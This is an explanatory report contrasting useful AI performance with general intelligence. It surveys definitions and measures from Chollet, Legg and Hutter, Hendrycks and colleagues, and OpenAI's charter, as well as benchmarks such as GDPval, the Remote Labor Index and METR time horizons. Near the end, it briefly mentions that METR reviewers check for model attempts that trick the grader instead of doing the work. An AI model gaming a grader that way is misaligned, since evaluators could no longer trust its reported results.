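# Useful AI performance and general intelligence: how they differ and what the evidence shows for each

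## What separates useful performance from general intelligence?

Useful performance is an AI system's success at tasks people want done, such as preparing a tax return or writing a working program. It depends only on the quality of the result, regardless of how the system acquired the ability. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Researchers define it in different ways and have no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general intelligence at about human level or above.

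Suppose a company trains a system on thousands of past tax returns from one country, each with the correct result attached, until it files new ones well. An accountant moves abroad, studies the manual for a tax code she has never seen, and after a few weeks files returns under it. The two may produce equally good returns, in which case a client who only wants a return has no reason to prefer either. But when a government rewrites its tax code, the accountant can learn the changes from the new manual, while the company may have to gather new returns and train its system again.

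Software can prepare taxes well without being able to learn. Ordinary tax software has no general ability and follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested whether language models could calculate US personal income tax, using the output of such software as its answer key. The leading models of mid-2025, which are now long out of date, could not reliably match it. They looked up the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

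### Why skill is weaker evidence in a machine

We can usually infer people's ability from their achievements. The AI researcher François Chollet explained why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), using chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it, and the same ability to learn could have been used to acquire many other skills. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test also tend to do well on the others, which supports the same inference.

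A machine can match human skill at a task without using the same abilities. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, observed that chess involves planning, memory, perception and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a program would need all of these to beat the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue needed almost none of them when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Chollet notes that neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

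Chollet says developers can "buy" skill, either by writing prior knowledge of the solution into the program or by supplying training data. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good move for every situation in its data and, in a new situation, returns the move for the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples, such a table could play any video game well. Adding examples from one game raises its score on that game but doesn't help it play a different one.

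Tests written for humans have the same problem, because their designers assume that nobody has practised for them. In the 1960s a programmer named Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests by carrying out reasoning that Evans had already done. Language models make the assumption even less safe. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that exams for people also rely on the candidate not having memorised large portions of the internet.

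None of this shows that a trained system lacks general intelligence. Chollet grants that a learning machine may well have it, but a high score on a task its developers prepared for is poor evidence either way. Some observers suspect that arguments like this one redefine intelligence after machines succeed. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), recalls that chess stopped counting as a proxy for thought once Deep Blue had won, and adds that human intelligence is uneven too. The complaint is often fair, but dropping chess was justified, because people had valued chess programs as evidence for the abilities on Newell's list, and Deep Blue turned out not to have them. A critic can avoid the charge by naming a test in advance and accepting the result.

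Psychologists draw a similar distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about new problems with little help from earlier learning, while crystallized intelligence is the use of knowledge and skills already learned. Raymond Cattell introduced the terms in the early 1940s. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) examines letters which indicate that Cattell adopted the underlying idea from another psychologist, Donald Hebb, who had called the two "intelligence A" and "intelligence B".

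Cattell's student John Horn illustrated the pair with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x and write

x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100.

A child who has never learned algebra may notice that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, which averages one each, so the answer must be 100. The algebraic solution relies on crystallized ability and the child's on fluid ability, but you can't tell from the answer which method was used. This is a much bigger problem when testing a model than when testing a child, because the model's training text may have included Horn's puzzle.

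### Four properties that come apart

Descriptions of AI as "capable" often conflate four properties. Breadth is the variety of tasks a system can do. Skill is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Adaptation is success in situations that are new to the system. Chollet would add that they must also be new to its developers, since a case the programmer foresaw is not really new. Robustness is giving the right answer every time, including after a small change to the question that should make no difference.

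The best-known chart of performance and generality is in *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). It sorts AI systems into narrow and general, then ranks each group by performance. It does not count a calculator as AI. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means at least the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" means at least the 99th, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. The paper rates Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and the chess engine Stockfish as a superhuman one. It classes ChatGPT as general but at the lowest level, "emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

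Their general column also requires the ability to learn new skills, so breadth and adaptation share a single heading. A system with enormous breadth and little capacity to learn has no natural place on the chart. That combination is what sceptics say the AI companies have built, so it helps to keep the two apart:

| System | Breadth | Level of skill | Adaptation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
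| Calculator | Arithmetic only | Beyond any person | None | Almost perfect |
| Chess engine | One game | Beyond any person | New positions, but no new games | High within chess |
| Early chatbot (ChatGPT in 2023) | Very wide | Modest, better on short essays and simple code | Some, from examples in the user's message | Low |
| Current agent | Very wide, including work on a computer | Expert or better on many tasks | Disputed | High on one try, lower over many |

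High skill does not guarantee robustness, even within one game. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. The program also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Current models show a milder form of the gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a group as passed only if a model answered all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the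 time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The actual pass rate is well above that, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions. The percentages probably overstate everyday failure, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Yet models of this generation have also helped produce machine-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which their mistakes on easy questions would not lead anyone to expect.

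### How developers make, run and test today's models

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion. Pretraining, the first stage, sets those values. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. A separate training program then adjusts the values to make the actual next word more probable. In Mitchell's example, "deserved" should be likely to follow "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and "grapes" should be very unlikely. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of web pages, books and transcripts. They choose no particular task at this stage, which largely explains why the resulting models can do so many different things.

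Developers turn the text predictor into a product by training it further. Human workers compare several of the model's answers and pick the best, and developers train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works most easily in verifiable domains, where a computer can check the answer, such as code that comes with tests.

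Companies now do this for office work too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for the AI labs, where models rehearse navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In Chollet's terms, the labs are buying skill. Patel took this as a sign that the labs do not expect their models to learn on the job any time soon, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. But he also reported the counterargument that it may be cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn it separately. The rehearsal alone therefore does not show how well the models could learn without it.

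Once training ends, the model's adjustable values normally stay fixed. Developers can still get better answers by letting the model use more test-time compute, the computation it spends on a problem before it answers. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries an approach, and drops it if it doesn't work. Kelly and colleagues found that this extra reasoning helped far less with questions about images than with text and symbols.

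A model also runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, keeps its notes, and sets the format in which it works. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it take many steps towards a goal. This complicates testing because a score reflects both the model and the harness. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose its parts and users interact with the whole. They acknowledge that a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Burnell and Kelly worked on as well as the other paper, instead allows one reply to each question and no tools, so that the results reflect the model. Both choices are defensible, but scores from the two kinds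 of test are not directly comparable.

Most of these scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of over eight thousand school-level math word problems. Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, so Burnell and colleagues want test sets that stay private. But a private test can still lack construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats this as the key issue for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning. It is less of an issue for useful performance. If the goal is correct tax returns, a large, realistic sample of tax returns tests almost exactly that. No sample of tasks tests general intelligence as directly, because developers can prepare for any list of tasks they can see.

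### Forecasts about two different events

Forecasters who say when "AGI" will arrive are often predicting different things. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan described it as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a person can. A machine could conceivably meet either description without meeting the other.

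In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) separates useful performance from general intelligence by forecasting a date for each, both at even odds. He gives 2028 for AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gives 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar role.

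People disagree about how far apart useful performance and general intelligence are. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stalled and the models lacked general intelligence, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate such work within five years. Patel disagreed, and guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. In a later essay, he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objected that each lab prepares its slides differently and the next small task will be different again, so somebody would have to build a training pipeline for each task,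 while a human assistant can just learn it on the job. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still held that AIs that can only leave themselves written notes between sessions will not do whole jobs as competently as people.

Mitchell makes the related point that jobs require someone to connect the tasks and adjust when circumstances change. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. A decade later there is a shortage of radiologists. This is only one forecast about one profession, and the image classifiers of 2016 were far narrower than today's models, so the example is not enough to establish her point. If Bricken is right, machines could take over most office work without ever learning a new trade by themselves, but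 if Patel is right, they would need that ability first.

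## How has general intelligence been defined so that it can be tested?

A testable definition of general intelligence must specify which tasks count and whether a machine is judged on doing them or on learning to do them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) grouped popular definitions of AGI along these lines into three clusters. Some researchers value learning in open-ended environments, others want machines to match the range of human mental abilities, and others care mainly about economic value. The same machine can do well under one definition and badly under another.

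### Reward across every computable environment

The broadest definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their setup, an agent acts, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar when it is right. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent notices if they are biased and changes its guess.

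To get a single number for an agent, Legg and Hutter add up its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas an irregular string of the same length usually has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 2^(−10), or about a thousandth.

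Legg and Hutter weight the environments because infinitely many of them cannot have equal shares of the total. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

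The formula ranks simple agents roughly as one would hope. Legg and Hutter describe a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue, which gets a high reward in chess and very little anywhere else. Agents that remember more steps or plan further ahead score higher still. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

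Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every possible input. K also depends on the machine that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it need not be. They showed how to choose a reference machine that gives enormous weight to an environment where any departure from one fixed pattern of behaviour means zero reward for ever. A version of AIXI built on a different machine can then score close to the minimum, while an agent that follows the pattern, however foolish, scores close to the maximum. Such machines are contrived, but researchers have not agreed on how to identify the natural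 ones.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They noted that the roughly sixteen simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight, so an agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but poor at trivial ones would score badly. Many of those simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does. Their version uses a finite sample of environments, limits the number of steps in each, and excludes environments where an agent can get stuck with no way to affect its reward. To make complexity computable, they add the logarithm of an environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. Rewards range from −1 to 1 and are balanced so that an agent acting at random averages zero and does not build up a good score just by playing for a long time.

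Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called their test "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get a score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs. The difficulty adapts to the agent, and they aimed to use the same test on a child, an ape or a program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical way to estimate the original formula. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, applied the anytime idea to a learning program. The examiner still has to choose a reference machine, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say the choice matters less as the sample grows.

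### Skill gained per unit of information

An agent could score well on Legg and Hutter's formula because its designers had built in good moves for the simple environments. The formula contains no term for what the agent knew beforehand. Chollet made prior knowledge part of the calculation in 2019. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they have not seen before. In his view the more intelligent one is whichever ends up with more skill. For a single task, the core of his measure is

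generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full version averages this over a chosen set of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Chollet measures GD, P and E using the same notion of shortest programs. Suppose the shortest program that can do a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

- **P, priors,** is the share of that program which the system's starting knowledge already supplies. If only 800 bits remain to be found, P is 0.2. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task adds almost nothing.
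- **E, experience,** is the share that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. If a fast learner has understood the task after ten examples, the next ninety do not count against it. A slow learner that needs all hundred has all hundred counted.
- **GD, generalization difficulty,** is the share still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. It is zero if that simple program also passes the test.
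- **θ and ω** are the level of skill required and the value that the person doing the measuring places on reaching it.
- **P(C)** is the probability of a particular course of training. The sum includes only courses that bring the system up to the required level, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these. Chollet gives the example of a program that learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails if the test point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Preparing for an uncertain future can therefore mean keeping information that was not needed in the past.

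Prior knowledge lowers the score by increasing the denominator and limiting the numerator, since a system that starts with 90% of the solution has at most 10% left to reach by generalizing. A system that could do the task before training therefore scores close to zero, however well it performs.

A fair comparison on these terms needs a shared set of tasks, a fixed level of skill and similar starting knowledge. Chollet proposes tasks that draw only on knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with. Babies expect objects to persist and not to act on each other at a distance. They also expect some things to pursue goals, and they have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. The tasks cannot use words or learned symbols, even arrows. Chollet built the first ARC test to this specification.

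The best-known difficulty is that nobody can calculate the terms in Chollet's formula, because they depend on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Even estimating the priors of a model trained on much of the internet is close to impossible. It is also unclear which system to measure. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. He would class a network trained to play one game as a skill program and attribute the intelligence to the training process. But a language model that learns a task from examples in the user's message could reasonably count as a learner itself, in which case everything it gained from pretraining would count as priors.

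*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word. Chollet himself says that his definition is not the one true definition. He also chose to leave computation, time and energy out of his formula, though he notes that others might add them. As a result, a model that spends a million dollars on test-time compute to solve a puzzle can get the same score as a child who solves it in a minute.

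### A human test battery for machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the test from psychology. For them, a machine counts as AGI once its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of an adult with a good education. For the list of abilities they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a descendant of the work on fluid and crystallized intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The framework has ten abilities worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. These are the results for two OpenAI models, both long since overtaken:

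| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

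On-the-spot reasoning is the closest of the ten abilities to fluid intelligence. One example is working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on right and wrong guesses. Chollet would presumably want it to dominate the score, but it carries the same weight as speed or hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally "to prioritize breadth", because they wanted to measure the whole range of an educated adult's mind without treating any one part as its core. The models improved most on this ability, which accounts for seven of the thirty points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.

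Adding the abilities into one score can let strength in one hide the absence of another. A model that could not store any new memories might score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI, because they require 100%, but a reader will naturally think it is close. For the same reason, GPT-5's score of 57% did not mean that 57% of the work toward AGI was done.

Human tests may also measure something different in a machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted in 2010 that fairly simple, specialised programs could do well on IQ tests, and two years later they published *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). A short set of tests works for people partly because people's abilities correlate, but whether machines' abilities do has to be tested separately. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities one at a time. They also specify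 kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best material available. This makes the test harder to train for, but two careful testers could arrive at different scores. Burnell and colleagues say existing efforts, including Chollet's, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid data on how people perform.

### Percentiles and paid work

The levels of AGI from Morris and colleagues, which range from "emerging" to "superhuman", also compare machines with people. To apply them, a tester would give a wide range of tasks to both the machine and skilled adults, and see which percentile the machine reaches on most of them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the systems of around 2024 reached only the lowest general level on this scale.

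Ranking a machine by its level on "most" tasks can produce odd results. A machine that beats 99% of skilled adults on 45 out of 100 tasks and fails the other 55 would rank below one that performs at the median on 60 and fails 40, though many employers would prefer the first. The chart also has no category between narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks in several fields. The levels also can't be applied without a list of tasks. To help supply one, Burnell and colleagues, whose paper follows up the same line of work at Google DeepMind, created a taxonomy of human mental abilities.

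OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had already proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks for which people get paid. The charter's definition can be tested without a theory of intelligence, by listing the kinds of work people do for money, comparing machines with workers on each, and checking whether the machines do better at more than half. In this report's terms, it is a definition of useful performance.

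This definition is weak because the list of tasks is vague and keeps changing. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, with different answers for each. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price may fall, and people may start charging for something else. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing. OpenAI has also used different wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which could be true of a machine that had never done any work. In 2026 the company published new principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that they put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had. AGI is still in the mission statement at the top of OpenAI's *Our principles*.

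Most of these definitions focus on how well a machine does on average and give little attention to how often it fails. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes an exception, a 2022 definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a person's. A machine that did every job very well nine times in ten might satisfy the charter but still be too unreliable to meet Marcus's definition.

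### Almanac and Rookie

Two invented AI systems, Almanac and Rookie, show how much the definitions can conflict. Almanac has broad abilities from training on an enormous amount of text and thousands of job simulations, but it cannot form lasting memories. Rookie knows almost nothing, but it learns fast and remembers what it learns.

For Chollet's measure, the task is to run an unfamiliar scheduling system, and the shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long. Almanac's training already covers 700 of those bits, so its priors are 0.7. Practice supplies another 200, which makes its experience 0.2. Its generalization difficulty can be at most 0.3, and we can suppose that it is 0.27. Its score is 0.27 ÷ 0.9, or 0.3. Rookie begins with only 100 bits and gains 500 from practice, so its priors are 0.1 and its experience is 0.5. With a generalization difficulty of 0.6, the fraction comes to 0.6 ÷ 0.6,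 or 1. Rookie reaches the required skill in only 80% of training runs, however, which brings its score down to 0.8. (Almanac always succeeds, and both θ and ω are set to 1.)

On the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, Almanac scores 76%. It gets all 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, 6 for reasoning, none for memory storage, and 40 across the other five abilities. Rookie scores 45%, with 2 points for the first three abilities combined, 9 for reasoning, 10 for memory storage, and 24 for the other five.

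To apply the charter's definition, suppose the economy consists of 100 equally valuable kinds of work. Almanac outperforms people at 60 of them and Rookie at 3.

| Definition | Almanac | Rookie | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet: learning efficiency on one new task | 0.3 | 0.8 | Rookie |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | 76% | 45% | Almanac |
| OpenAI's charter: share of valuable work | 60% | 3% | Almanac |

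If Almanac works autonomously, it already counts as AGI under the charter, but it falls 24 points short on the human battery and does poorly on Chollet's measure. Almanac would still be the right choice for a company that needs work done this week.

If Rookie spent a year on the job and mastered one new kind of work each week, it would end the year outperforming people at 55 kinds and would also qualify as AGI under the charter. Six weeks later it would overtake Almanac, which would still be at 60 because it cannot learn anything lasting until its developers retrain it. Rookie's score on the battery would also rise as it picked up knowledge, but its score under Chollet's formula would not, because he assumes for simplicity that a system returns to its starting state before each task. If he counted the year's learning as priors, Rookie could score lower on related tasks even as it became far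 more useful.

### Should anyone use the concept at all?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field should drop AGI as a goal. They argue that people are specialists who do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him. They think he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They would aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also take on useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks and give much less weight to breadth. They expect specialised systems to perform best.

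Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but a person can be more general than a chess program without being able to solve every possible problem.

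They also argue that definitions like Legg and Hutter's set an impossible goal, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But the theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, and Chollet observes that the problems we meet in our universe are not. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments much more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

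Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, which have little to do with running on the savanna, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore treats generality as a matter of degree, tied to a particular range of tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. Much of this dispute is over the word "general", and their own proposal would raise the same practical questions as his. Comparing how quickly two systems adapt still requires deciding which tasks are important, how good is good enough, and what each system knew at the start.

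In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that a system can be more or less general, depending on the range of goals it can achieve in a range of environments. But they reject the assumption that every mind can be placed on a single scale, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. To build such a scale, someone has to divide mental life into types of task and decide how much each type counts. Equally reasonable ways of doing this will give the same machine very different scores.

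Some writers call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so such errors don't prove that a system understands nothing, as critics often claim. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't establish that a machine has the wider abilities that tend to accompany one in humans. This is a good argument against drawing conclusions from a single success or failure, but it is much weaker when there is a pattern, such as a system doing well on familiar tasks and failing on nearly every unfamiliar one.

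*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* defends the concept but concedes that there is no mature theory of generality and no way to quantify the range of challenges a mind can meet. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence. It argues that some methods are still plainly more general than others. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas close relatives of the algorithm that mastered Go also set records in chess and learned to play Atari games. The supplement recommends asking how much a system learns, not how much it knows. In its example, two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may get to the shops faster, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been.

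Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The choice of weights matters little when one system does better at nearly everything, as Legg and Hutter's crude learner does against Deep Blue, but it matters a great deal for Almanac and Rookie because each is far better than the other at something people might reasonably care about.

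## How is useful performance measured, and how far has it come?

A tester can measure useful performance by giving a model a real piece of work and checking whether the result is good enough, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough. Researchers have asked professionals to compare a model's work with a person's, asked whether a client would accept a whole project, and estimated the length of the tasks a model can complete. Results depend heavily on which measure is used. In autumn 2025, the best model on one test matched or beat an expert in almost half the comparisons, while the best agent on another produced acceptable work for one project in forty.

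### Comparison with an expert

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with people who do the job for a living. The name comes from gross domestic product, which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes as the starting point for choosing the tasks. They cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. As Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain in *GDPval*, a comparison works like this:

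1. A professional turns a piece of typical work into a task, with instructions and any files the job requires. These professionals have 14 years of experience on average.
2. The professional does the task, which gives the testers a human version.
3. A model receives the same instructions and files and produces its own version.
4. An expert in the occupation looks at both without knowing which is which, picks the better one or calls a tie, and writes down why.

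The full *GDPval* set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. One accounting task is to draw up a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties.

The best model in the original GDPval paper won or tied 47.6% of the time, but that figure is well out of date. Peters's *TAI #183* described a breakthrough on GDPval when GPT-5.2 came out a few months later. OpenAI left the test out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

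A model could score 50% and still do worse than the experts, because ties count in its favour. If it won 35 comparisons out of 100, tied 15 and lost 50, it would score 50%, but the experts would score 65% by the same rule. The judging also isn't perfectly blind, since an expert may recognise a model by its style.

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI judges instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model to compare the two versions, hiding where each came from and balancing the order in which they appeared. In a check with three AI judges, each pair agreed on only 72% to 77% of verdicts. Switching judges would change about one verdict in four, though a model's overall score might change much less if the disagreements cancel out.

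GDPval also measures little of how a job unfolds over several weeks. Peters wanted OpenAI to add a much wider variety of tasks, and work that goes through several steps and rounds of revision.

### Would a client accept the whole job?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client asked for, because clients usually need the whole project to be usable. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

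In October 2025, the best agent automated six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The evaluators found work below a professional standard in 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed files in 35.7%.

These results came out within weeks of GDPval's 47.6%. The two tests use different kinds of work, which probably explains part of the gap, but much of it could also arise because the chances of error add up across a project's requirements. If a project has 20 requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet 18 on average, and an expert comparing its work with a human's might well be impressed. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power).

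The 2.5% figure is more than a year old, so it shouldn't be treated as a limit on today's agents. In June 2026, Dunham's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that agents rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the Remote Labor Index. By November, the technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe was writing in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) that AI could complete entire remote-work projects unassisted. Both can be right, since an agent can finish some projects by itself and still fail most of them.

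### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by how long tasks take people, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take a model well under an hour. The horizon is therefore not the length of time a model can work alone, though people often mistake it for that.

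METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without good human times. Each model then attempts each task six times, a program grades the attempts, and reviewers look for attempts in which the model tricked the grader instead of doing the work.

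The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains in *METR Time Horizons* that METR uses logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half.

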